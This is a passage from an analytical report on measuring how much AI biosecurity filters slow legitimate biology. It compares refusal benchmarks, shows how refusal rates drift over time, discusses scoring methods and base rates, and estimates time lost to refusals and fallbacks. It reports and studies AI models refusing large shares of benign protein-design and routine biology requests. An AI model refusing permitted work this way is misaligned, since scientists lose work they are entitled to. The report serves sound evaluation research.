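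Laboratories that gained access early make a poor control group for those that gained it later. Suppose that every laboratory saves two more hours a week with each month of access, as its staff learn what the model can do. Laboratory A gains access in January and B at the end of May. By the end of July, B's saving has risen from zero to four hours a week, but A's has also risen by four since the end of May, so the comparison shows no effect. The control group should contain only laboratories that don't yet have access.

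### Applicants near an approval threshold

If reviewers score applications and admit everyone above a fixed mark, applicants just above it should closely resemble those just below. With a pass mark of 70, a researcher who scored 71 and one who scored 69 differ mainly in whether they got access. The company holds the scores, but it would need permission to follow up the applicants it turned down.

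This design fails if the programme doesn't score applicants numerically. A check that someone works at a recognised institution gives only a yes or a no, and people who pass it differ in many ways from people who fail. The design also fails if reviewers raise the scores of borderline applicants they like, which would show up as unusually many scores at 70 and very few at 69.

Few applicants will score close enough to the line to be compared. If 1,000 people apply and 50 score within two points of it, there are about 25 on each side. If the time AI saves typically varies by five hours a week between researchers, groups of 25 can reliably detect only a difference of about four hours or more. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to lower the line, but not for someone estimating how much restricting AI access slows biology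 as a whole.

### Random assignment among vetted users

The strongest design is a randomized experiment. A company gives looser limits to a random half of the researchers it has already vetted for, say, three months, then compares the two halves. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so there is no need to assume that they would have changed in the same way without the looser limits. A new model released halfway through doesn't bias the comparison because both groups get it, though it may change how much the limits matter. The extra risk is small if the company was going to give all of them looser limits anyway.

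Only the developer can run this experiment, because only it can change the filter for each account. Participants would record their hours, and experts would grade a sample of their work without knowing which group it came from. Blind grading matters because participants will soon notice which group they are in, and those who still meet refusals may exaggerate the time they lose. With the same five-hour variation between researchers, detecting a difference of one hour a week would take about 400 people in each group.

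The main threat to validity is that colleagues share answers. If a researcher with looser limits passes on what the model wrote to a restricted colleague in the same laboratory, the study will understate the effect of the limits. Assigning whole laboratories together solves this but requires more participants. Researchers in the restricted group may also turn to another company's model. Their results then show how much the limits hinder research after workarounds, which is the right measure of the loss to science but not of the value of the blocked answers.

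The experiment can't measure what happens to people who never applied. In the mouse study, much of the gain came from scientists who had not used the mice before, and the equivalent newcomers to AI would not be in either group. To include some of them, a company could invite randomly selected small laboratories to apply, help them with the paperwork, and compare them a year later with laboratories it did not invite.

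## Counting how often AI models refuse legitimate biology

The formula for lost hours uses the share of scientists' requests that a model blocks. Outsiders can try to estimate this share by sending the model test questions and counting the refusals. Three teams published large tests like this in 2026. The refusal rates they reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on harmless or routine requests range from about 2% to 58%, so anyone who uses one of these figures needs to know how the team chose its questions.

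### RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts like the EGFR set described earlier, so a difference in refusals within a set should come mainly from the target. They assigned each target a risk level using fixed rules. A human protein with no biosecurity flag is benign. A protein is borderline if its organism needs a high-containment laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens. It is dual-use if it comes from a select agent or a pathogen that needs maximum containment, or if the UniProt protein database labels it a toxin. In May 2026 the team sent each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times and had other language models classify the answers.

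Across all three levels, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The benign level matters most for measuring the harm from mistaken refusals. Kimi refused 91.5% of benign requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 models refused 6% or less.

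Much of the variation in refusal rates was between companies. Anthropic's four models refused 44% of benign prompts, 93% of borderline ones and all the dual-use ones, while the other models averaged 13%, 17% and 25%. After adjusting for the task and the risk level, Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by answers) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. The plausible range is wide, from 6 to 78, because the estimate depends on only four Anthropic models. Nearly all of the Anthropic models' refusals came with the same policy reason, which suggests a filter around the model more than case-by-case judgement.

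Even on harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 33% with Opus 4.6 to 77% with Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression because the newer model refused no more dual-use prompts, though the test could not have shown an improvement, since Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

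All five team members work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and write that they had run into such refusals themselves on routine tasks. They published the code and all the prompts except 15 openly harmful ones used as a check, so others can repeat the main test.

### BioSecBench-Refusal

RefusalBench uses single questions, but many biologists now use agents, models that work through a task in steps, opening files and running programs. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that gives it files and tools on 107 tasks from 14 experts, with each task run three times.

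Of these, 61 are routine tasks that the experts adapted from published studies. In one, the agent designs small proteins to bind a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. The other 46 conceal a hazard. For example, a user asks for help producing a protein from an attached file, and only someone who inspects the sequence will see that the protein is a toxin.

Refusals ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and Claude Opus models refused most often on both. Most refusals came from the company's filter before the model began to reason. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

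Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than concealed hazards. The choice of tasks made this likely, because the routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the experts wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning signs. The result is good evidence that filters react to wording, but it is a poor guide to how they treat the mix of requests that real users send.

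Wintermute and colleagues also warn that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and that a developer could reasonably refuse some of them. Their refusal rates therefore combine mistaken refusals with ones a developer could reasonably choose. About 10% of the 5,136 runs produced no usable result. The team counted these as not blocked, so the true rates are higher if some of those runs were silent refusals.

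The team comes from LatchBio and American Wetware. LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it gains if models refuse less. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware as saying of using AI for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration". The team has released only two of the 107 tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how typical the rest are.

In a later run, LatchBio found that xAI's Grok 4.6 was the only model to answer more than half of the routine tasks and refuse more than half of the concealed hazards. A model could meet that standard and still refuse almost half of the routine tasks. Nearly all of Grok's refusals came from its own reasoning rather than a filter. In one task, it detected a mismatch between the user's harmless cover story and the attached file.

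### BioTIER

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built the largest of the three sets. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts by 15 experts, who had to agree on each one over three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three tiers:

- 249 concern catastrophic harm, and SecureBio thinks models should refuse them for almost everyone.
- 149 concern dual-use research, which SecureBio would open to verified researchers but not to the public.
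- 144 are benign, and models should always answer them.

The team sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models, mostly between April and July 2026. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, followed by Opus 4.7 at 78.7%. Refusal rates on the two hazardous tiers combined ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Sonnet 4.6.

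SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes from this that over-refusal of legitimate science is "a minority failure mode". That is fair for mistaken refusals of questions like these, but BioTIER counts a refusal in the dual-use tier as a success, even when the request could easily come from an honest scientist. In one such prompt, a researcher asks for help defending the scientific need for a vaccine project that a biosafety committee has flagged.

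The benign score therefore leaves out policy cost. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the model's developer, reports that Beam refused 2.8% of the benign prompts but 67.3% of the dual-use ones (about 100 of 149).

Two philanthropic funders paid for BioTIER, and several AI firms helped cover its costs. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no part in the design or analysis. SecureBio's interest is the opposite of LatchBio's, since SecureBio can argue for strong safeguards more easily if they do little to hinder legitimate users. Neither interest is evidence that anyone miscounted. Either could more easily influence which requests a team considers typical than how it counts refusals.

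### Why the three tests disagree

The table gives the share of benign or routine requests that some of the same models refused.

| Model | RefusalBench, benign | BioSecBench-Refusal, routine | BioTIER, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | – | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | – | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 44% | about 2% or less |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | – | 2% to 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | – | about 2% or less |

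Part of the gap comes from the type of task. BioTIER's benign prompts are mostly short and conceptual, such as a request to compare the ways cells die during viral infections. RefusalBench's prompts call for a design protocol, and filters treat instructions more strictly than explanations. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of agent tasks, shows the same pattern. Three Claude models each refused more than half of the attempts to design DNA fragments, but no Claude model refused to write code for a laboratory robot. SecureBio also reports that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of its own tests of pathology and molecular biology, although GPT-5.4 answered at least 98% of BioTIER's benign prompts.

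Refusal rates also depend on how close the prompts are to the risk boundary. Of BioTIER's 144 benign prompts, 60 are harmless questions about risky subjects, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, and the other 84 cover ordinary biology. Sonnet 4.6 refused the equivalent of 34 prompts, and Marshall and colleagues found that its refusals clustered near the boundary. If all 34 were among the 60 questions about risky subjects, the model refused 57% of those and none of the ordinary biology prompts. The 24% refusal rate in the table would then mostly reflect how many prompts of each kind SecureBio wrote.

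The teams also defined legitimate work differently. RefusalBench judges a task by the database entry for its target, BioSecBench-Refusal by whether someone has published similar work, and BioTIER by what experts would let any member of the public read. BioSecBench-Refusal classes the cobra toxin task as routine because antivenom researchers have published such work. RefusalBench's rules would place the same task in the dual-use level because it involves a snake toxin, and a refusal at that level counts in the model's favour.

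Finally, the teams tested different systems. A model's answers depend on the filters around it and on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives. When Weidener and colleagues told Amazon's Nova Pro to refuse whenever in doubt, its refusals on a sample of prompts rose from zero to 87%. Telling Sonnet 4.6 that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher backfired, raising its refusals of benign prompts from 42% to 62%.

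The access route may also explain the strangest result in the table, which is that Kimi K2.6 refused 92% of benign protein-design prompts in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of the hazardous prompts in BioTIER. Kimi is an open-weight model, so different companies can host it with different filters, and Weidener and colleagues reached many models through intermediary services. Nobody has confirmed that a host's filter caused the refusals, but the 94.6% at the top of RefusalBench's range shouldn't be treated as a property of Kimi itself.

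BioTIER's benign score probably underestimates how often models refuse working biologists, because it includes few of the practical dual-use requests that professionals make. The routine score in BioSecBench-Refusal probably overestimates refusals for biology in general, because the experts chose tasks with alarming vocabulary, but it may be about right for a laboratory that studies toxins or viruses. RefusalBench is informative mainly about protein design.

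### Answers that are only partly there

All three headline rates count only outright refusals, but a model can also answer and leave out the step the scientist needed. Weidener and colleagues classified responses as full answers, partial answers, evasive answers or outright refusals. On dual-use prompts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the time, gave a partial answer 64% of the time and gave a full answer only 16% of the time. Across all the models, counting partial and evasive answers as refusals raises the refusal rate on benign prompts from 20% to 38%.

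BioTIER's graders count a partial answer as an answer if it contains some of the information the user wanted. That makes sense for measuring danger, since an attacker may be able to use half of a hazardous protocol. But the same rule inflates the benign scores, because half of a harmless protocol may be useless to a scientist.

Counting every partial answer as an effect of restrictions would overstate their effect. In nine models that often gave partial answers to dual-use prompts, only about a third of those answers mentioned safety or misuse. The rest may have been incomplete because the model wasn't capable of a fuller answer. To tell which answers were incomplete because of restrictions, researchers would need the same model's answers without them, which only the developer can supply.

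The refusal rate also depends on how a refusal is defined. In one passage, Weidener and colleagues define the headline rate as outright refusals plus empty or irrelevant responses, but in their results tables they count outright refusals plus evasive answers. For GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts, the rate is 31% under the first definition and 42% under the second.

Automated graders also make mistakes. In a follow-up test, one of the three judge models judged 58% of the answers it read to be unresponsive, although many were long and technical. DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93% of prompts in one version of the test when the team counted those labels as refusals, and 15% when it left them out. The team found the problem by reading the answers.

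### How refusal rates drift

Developers change their filters after release, often without changing the model's name. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run. Refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fell from 67% to 52% for GPT-5.5 and from 80% to 68% for Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. Scores on the benign prompts moved by no more than about two percentage points, so over those weeks the changes affected estimates of safety much more than estimates of how often models refuse legitimate biology.

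SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results from regular BioTIER runs since early October. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, answered 37.3% of the benign and near-boundary prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5. It refused about 99% of hazardous prompts on both dates. SecureBio traced the increase in answers to the filter blocking less often, rather than a change in the model's own behaviour.

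On October 29, Opus 5.5 refused the equivalent of 90 of the 144 prompts. Only 60 prompts are near the boundary, so it must have refused at least 30 of the 84 on ordinary biology, more than a third. Constantinides and Quick had a similar experience when the same model refused their question about removing human DNA from samples. By November 5 the refusals had fallen to about 62, and nearly all of them could have been near the boundary. SecureBio's post doesn't give the actual split between boundary and ordinary prompts.

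The hazardous score barely changed, so most of the blocks that Anthropic removed had probably been stopping harmless questions for little benefit. BioTIER consists of plain, single questions, so it can't show whether a looser filter is easier to jailbreak.

Treating the October figure as typical of the whole quarter would put benign refusals at 63%. If the filter blocked 63% for four weeks and 43% for the other eight, the average is 50%. Calculating that average requires repeated testing, because the developer may not announce the change. Anthropic said in general terms that it had continued to reduce false positives, but it did so on November 9, in the document accompanying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, after SecureBio's test had already detected the change.

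Drift also makes it risky to apply one model's refusal rate to the next. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the suspension, it said it had made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so RefusalBench's figures for Opus 4.7 in May were a poor guide to Fable 5 in June. Results can also differ between versions of a model with the same name. LatchBio's good result for Grok 4.6 applies to the version xAI was serving at the time, and earlier versions had done worse.

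### Combining the two error rates in one score

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on hazardous prompts, and one that answers everything gets a perfect score on benign ones. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two:

J = share of hazardous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds of prompt at the same rate scores 0. For Opus 5.5, the share of benign prompts refused is 100% minus the share answered.

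| Claude Opus 5.5 | Hazardous refused | Benign refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2026 | 99% | 62.7% | 0.36 |
| November 5, 2026 | 99% | 43.3% | 0.56 |

J helps identify models that look safe only because they refuse so much. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate in RefusalBench but a J of 0.04. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in refusal rate and had the highest J, 0.79.

Models with very different errors can get the same score. On BioTIER, Sonnet 4.6 refused 96% of hazardous prompts and 24% of benign ones. In July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 74% of hazardous prompts and about 2% of benign ones. Both have a J of roughly 0.7, but the difference between them would matter to a biologist and to a security official, because Gemini let through about seven times as many hazardous prompts and Sonnet blocked about twelve times as many benign ones.

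The equal weighting implies a judgement about harm. Suppose that a share p of all requests is dangerous, that each dangerous request the filter misses does harm H on average, and that each harmless request it blocks costs c. Then:

expected loss per request = p × share missed × H + (1 − p) × share blocked × c

Ranking filters by J matches ranking them by this loss only if p × H equals (1 − p) × c. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, H has to be about 100,000 times c. If a scientist loses half an hour to each block, ranking by J treats a miss as equivalent to about 50,000 lost hours, or nearly 30 years of one person's working time. That weight could be far too low if a miss has a real chance of contributing to an epidemic, or far too high if most dangerous requests come from people who could never act on the answer. Anyone making these estimates should report the two rates separately and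 state the weights.

J also depends on which prompts count as hazardous. When Weidener and colleagues calculated it with their dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.13. With the 15 openly harmful prompts, it scored 0.92. The dual-use calculation penalises Gemini for helping with tasks that have a legitimate purpose, so it counts refusing them as a success rather than as a cost of the policy.

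### Why benchmark rates are not rates in use

Hazardous prompts make up 73% of BioTIER. A filter that caught 99% of them and flagged 1% of the benign prompts would stop 394 hazardous prompts and one or two benign ones, so almost every block would look justified.

In real use dangerous requests are presumably very rare. Suppose again that the share is one in 100,000, and that a service receives 10 million requests:

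- 100 requests are dangerous, and the filter catches 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 1%, or 99,999.

The same filter now stops about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Catching every dangerous request would hardly change that ratio, but cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to about 100. The ratio also depends on how rare dangerous requests are assumed to be. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, the ratio would be about 100 even with the original filter.

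The mix of harmless requests that users send also differs from the benchmark's. If Sonnet 4.6 refuses 57% of near-boundary prompts and no others, its refusal rate is 24% on BioTIER's benign prompts, 42% of which are near the boundary. The rate would be about 1% for a biology teacher with 2% of requests near the boundary, and 46% for a virology laboratory with 80%.

Developers have published little about real traffic. The main figure is still Anthropic's launch average, in which the filter affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That average includes users who never ask about biology, and it counts sessions rather than requests. If every session had 20 requests and the filter stopped one in each affected session, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests. The 85% cut in August comes from Anthropic's own tests, not real traffic.

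Laboratories can collect some of the missing data themselves. According to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, Fable 5's API has returned machine-readable refusal codes for blocked requests since June 11. A laboratory that logs these codes can calculate the block rate for its own mix of work.

### Building a sound test set

A team that wants the share blocked for a particular group of scientists can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure.

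1. **Sample real work.** Ask a random selection of laboratories to record everything they would put to a model over two weeks, including requests they would normally hold back for fear of a block. Keep the attached files, since an agent's filter may react to them. Experts who invent prompts tend to write the interesting cases, and those are often near the boundary.

2. **Label the requests before testing.** At least two specialists who work for neither the developer nor the laboratories should sort each request, without seeing how any model responds. One label should record whether the developer's rules allow it, and another whether a legitimate scientist would plausibly make it. Together, the two labels separate error cost from policy cost. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their automated test can't separate justified refusals from excessive ones at the borderline level without expert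 labels like these.

3. **Add controls.** Matched versions of the same task, as in RefusalBench, help to show whether the target or the wording caused a refusal. A small set of clearly harmful requests, which the team keeps private, identifies models that answer everything. Three of the 19 models in RefusalBench refused only one in 75 attempts at such requests, so their low refusal rates on benign work are no sign of good judgement.

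4. **Use enough different requests.** To measure a refusal rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, a team needs roughly 460 independent requests. Repeating a prompt shows whether the model is consistent, but doesn't make the sample of topics any wider. BioTIER's 144 benign prompts, run ten times each, are still 144 questions, which leaves a margin of about seven points either way on a rate of 24%. Zero refusals doesn't mean a rate of zero. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of a screening tool for software that designs genomes, reports no refusals among 288 legitimate research plans, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Even that limit assumes independent plans, whereas the developers had generated theirs from fixed templates. They later found two phrasings outside the set that did cause false refusals.

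5. **Test the system that scientists use.** Run the requests through the same app, programming interface or agent software, with the same standing instructions. Record the date and which model answered, because a fallback can look like an ordinary reply. Repeat the test at least monthly, and always after a new release.

6. **Grade the answers on a scale.** Separate full, partial, evasive and refused answers from technical failures. Specialists should check a sample from every model, since an automated grader can fail on one model's style and not on another's. Publish the rate both with and without partial answers.

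7. **Weight by use.** Calculate a refusal rate for each type of request, multiply it by that type's share of the group's requests, and add up the results. If a group's work is 70% data analysis with 2% refused, 20% protein design with 40% refused and 10% virology with 90% refused, its overall rate is 18.4%. The plain average of the three rates, 44%, would more than double the estimated loss. Keep some of the requests out of any published version, because a developer that trains its filter on the public ones will improve its score without necessarily blocking less of anyone's work.

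## Measuring the time and quality lost when help is refused, downgraded or missing

A biologist whose request is blocked may lose two minutes or a whole project, and a refusal rate doesn't show which. The cost formula uses the hours lost per blocked request. Estimating them means following the work after the block to see whether the job was finished, how long it took and how good the result was.

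### Jobs that stop partway

One refusal can stop a job with many steps. The earlier example assumed that refusals were independent, so a 5% chance of refusal at each of ten steps left about 60% of jobs to finish. But filters react to subject matter, so refusals tend to cluster. If the filter refuses every step of the same 5% of jobs, because they all concern a virus, the other 95% finish. If no job meets more than one refusal, ten steps at 5% each stop half of all jobs. Because the same refusal rate per step can leave anywhere from 50% to 95% of jobs to finish, it is safer to count finished jobs directly than to estimate them from that rate.

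The hours lost also depend on whether the software saves its progress. If each step takes an hour, even when it ends in a refusal, a laboratory that has to start again after every refusal needs 13.4 hours on average to complete ten steps, compared with 10.5 if it can repeat only the refused step. But repeating a step works only when refusals are partly random. If the filter always blocks a step, the scientist has to do it some other way or give up.

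*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can operate specialised protein-design software. The team, from SecureBio, split a design job into a planning task and eight steps, from finding the protein's structure to ranking the finished designs, and ran each ten times. Seven of the 15 models refused every task, even the one that only involved finding a structure in a public database. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier version of the test, in which three of six models refused everything.

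These refusals were probably deliberate. The task was to redesign a protein from a human virus to enhance its pathogenic properties, and Cai and colleagues presume that the developers chose to block such work. Any loss to a legitimate virologist therefore results from the policy, and seven in 15 is not an estimate of how often refusals stop ordinary protein design.

Even without refusals, most of these jobs would have failed. Cai and colleagues estimate a model's chance of completing the job by multiplying its success rates on the eight steps. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two best performers, got a perfect score every time on four steps, but only 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of the time on the others, so its estimated chance of completing the job is 2.7%. A 5% chance of refusal at each step would lower that to 1.8%, a loss of about one completed job in 100. For a model that succeeds 99% of the time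 at each step, the same refusal rate would cut completion from 92% to 61%, a loss of 31 in 100. A filter can therefore prevent many more jobs from being completed as the model behind it improves, even if it blocks no more requests than before.

Scientists can also do a step themselves when the model fails or refuses. Cai and colleagues had 11 experts do three of the tasks without AI, with time limits of one hour for planning, four for running the design software and two for choosing the best designs. The experts averaged 0.86 out of 1 with the software, the same as Claude Sonnet 4. They scored 0.70 at choosing designs, compared with about 0.9 for the two best models, and 0.55 at planning, compared with 0.88. So an expert who loses the model's help with the software mainly loses time, while one who loses its help with planning may also end up with a worse plan. The seven experts with hands-on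 experience of such tools averaged 0.94 with the software, and the other four averaged 0.72. This gap is uncertain because the groups are small, but it suggests that a refusal harms people who are new to a method more.

### What a weaker model costs

With fallback, the job continues on a weaker model. That model may refuse some requests too, so the average loss is:

loss per flagged request = a × (strong − weak) + (1 − a) × (strong − none)

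Here *a* is the share of flagged requests that the weaker model answers. The other terms are the quality of the result with the stronger model, with the weaker model and with neither.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a rare direct comparison in protein design between Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, and Opus 4.8, the original fallback for Fable 5. Each model had 48 hours to design binders against the same set of proteins. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the binders and tested whether they stuck to their targets. The table's last column is calculated from the hit rates.

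| How the binders were designed | Share that bound | Designs needed for ten binders |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% | 37 |
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% | 44 |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% | 28 |
| Typical campaign today | 10–15% | 67–100 |

A scientist who fell back from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8 would have had to test about 18% more designs to get the same number of binders. Even that gap may be due to chance. Each model submitted about 390 designs in the shared session (30 for each of 13 targets), so the 4.1-point difference in hit rate has a margin of error of about six points either way. Mythos Preview's hit rate rose by 8.4 points when it worked on one target at a time with more computing power for each, though that version also included two extra targets.

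The weaker model, Opus 4.8, did better than Mythos Preview on one target, TNFα. This protein triggers inflammation, and drugs such as Humira block it. Opus 4.8 designed several working binders against TNFα, while Mythos Preview designed none, and Anthropic could not explain why. A laboratory working on TNFα would have gained from the fallback to Opus 4.8.

The loss grows quickly if the weaker model refuses. If Opus answers every flagged request, the loss is 4.1 percentage points. If it refuses all of them, the loss is 14.2 points, assuming a hit rate with neither model of 12.5%, the middle of the typical range. If it refuses half, the loss is 0.5 × 4.1 + 0.5 × 14.2, or about nine points. Opus models refused many of the protein-design prompts in RefusalBench, so anyone estimating the loss should test the fallback model for refusals as well as for skill.

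The 14.2-point gap between Mythos Preview and a typical campaign probably overstates what the model adds. In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, the computational biologist Claus Wilke (2026) gives several other explanations. He notes that Claude only operated existing design tools, using a 16,000-word set of instructions that a protein-design expert must have written. Some of the tools may have been newer than those its human rivals used. The targets were well known from earlier competitions, so Claude could have looked up what had worked before, although Anthropic tried to limit this by adding two recent competition targets and requiring original designs. Wilke also suspects some luck, since nobody would be discussing the experiment if the designs had failed.

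Wilke doesn't think computing power explains the result, because leading groups spend similar amounts. But Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) acknowledges that the budget of up to $10,000 per target was more than the vast majority of protein designers could afford. Adaptyv Bio, which sells binder testing and partnered with Anthropic on the project, concluded that Claude was at least as good as an expert at running the available tools. If a group that already has such an expert loses the model, the expert may have to spend weeks more on the work, but the designs may be no worse.

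For some work, fallback causes no loss of time or quality. Anthropic also gave the raw files from two standard chemical tests of a compound's identity and purity to Opus 5, which anyone can use. Opus processed them in 23 and 19 minutes and matched the laboratory's results.

The time saved in that example depends on what the model is compared with. Anthropic says such analysis typically takes a chemist half an hour to an hour per sample. The laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on work for each spectrum from one of the tests, and the finished report for that test arrived four days after the first measurement. An estimator could put the time lost without the model at two minutes, an hour or four days. The cost formula requires hands-on time. The four days include waiting behind other samples, and they matter only if the next experiment can't start without the report.

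### Company case studies and a controlled trial

Most evidence on drug development comes from companies describing their own projects. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) covers partnerships with six organisations. Long Yue, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives figures for several of them:

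- Enveda used Claude to check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven more, and staff time fell from over 25 hours to under three.
- Divergence Labs, which is developing a treatment for food allergy, got about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. Early screening found 20 that could strip the allergy antibody IgE from immune cells, and three of those beat the standard drug.
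- BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants of its drug candidates in ten weeks and improved the binding of the best one more than tenfold.

None of these cases compares a stronger model with a weaker one, so they don't measure the time or quality lost in a fallback. Enveda saved at least 22 hours compared with manual review. If Opus could have done the same review, a Fable user whose request fell back to Opus would still have saved those hours. BigHat's scientists and automated laboratory contributed to its result, and the company ran no parallel project without Claude. Anthropic also chose which partnerships to publicise.

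Some comparisons mix different kinds of time. Claude drafted one regulatory document for Enveda in four hours, while people take about three months to do similar work. Those three months probably include waiting and other duties, so an estimator can't count them all as labour saved.

The Enveda case suggests that some large savings come from work the filter doesn't block. Long reports that the company's manufacturing chemists had spent up to 75% of their working time on documents. They would keep most of the possible benefit under a filter that blocks virology but allows help with paperwork.

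The evidence on laboratory automation has the same weakness. Weidener and colleagues cite a laboratory run by GPT-5 that cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by 40%. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds, while people only prepared reagents and handled supplies. The 40% figure doesn't show how much a weaker model or ordinary optimisation software would have reduced the cost.

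Scientists without access to a model can sometimes benefit from what others do with it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an internal model had made more than 30 open-source biology programs run about four times as fast on average. It released the improved code, so virologists with restricted access can use it too. But outsiders have to wait for the company to pick their problem. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes an internal model designing proteins to bind scorpion toxins. Outside laboratories tested 211 of these proteins. An antivenom laboratory without special access could expect the Fable filter to block similar work.

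A controlled trial gives firmer evidence, though on a different question. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a laboratory with or without language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, and the models had no safety classifiers.

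Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. AI may therefore have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

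This trial measured how much beginners gained from using mid-2025 models rather than no model. Working biologists might gain less because they already know much of what a model can tell them, or more because they ask better questions and notice mistakes. Participants who asked for help with cloning DNA often got wrong sequences and reagents, which a trained molecular biologist would be more likely to catch. No AI company appears to have published a trial in which working biologists use the same model with and without its restrictions.

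### What biologists report

Many biologists have complained about refusals, including the disease modeller who wrote about "Hello", but there is no good count of the hours lost. Weidener and colleagues write that they saw the same prompts get useful answers from one company and flat refusals from another within a week. These accounts are credible evidence of what can happen, but none gives a number of hours, and people who had no trouble had little reason to write about it. There appears to be no published survey of the time lost by a random sample of biologists.

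Such a survey would also have to account for how badly people judge the value of AI help. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. A scientist who keeps getting refusals is in much the same position as the participants without AI, and may overestimate how much the missing answers would have helped.

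People can even be wrong about whether AI saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 programmers. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think people now estimate the effect on their speed more accurately.

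Usage data can help check such estimates. Participants with AI in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day. If a biologist sends that many, the filter blocks 5% of them, and each block wastes ten minutes, the biologist loses about 12 minutes a day. Someone who reports losing two hours a day must be hitting many more blocks, losing far more time to each one, or overestimating. Researchers could help distinguish between these explanations by asking people to describe their most recent block and checking the answers against their logs.

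### Knowledge that a model never learned

Removing material from a model's training data produces no refusals to count. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by training text models from scratch with and without documents related to biological weapons. Suspect documents were identified with a keyword list, and in some versions a classifier then checked them. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

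These results don't show that filtering is harmless to science. General tests contain very little virology, so a model could become almost useless to a virologist while its general score barely changed. The test of dangerous biology is a better guide to the harm to science, because it covers subjects such as viral vectors for gene therapy. A near-chance score on that test is good for security but also means that the model would give a gene therapist little help. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply exactly to the largest commercial models.

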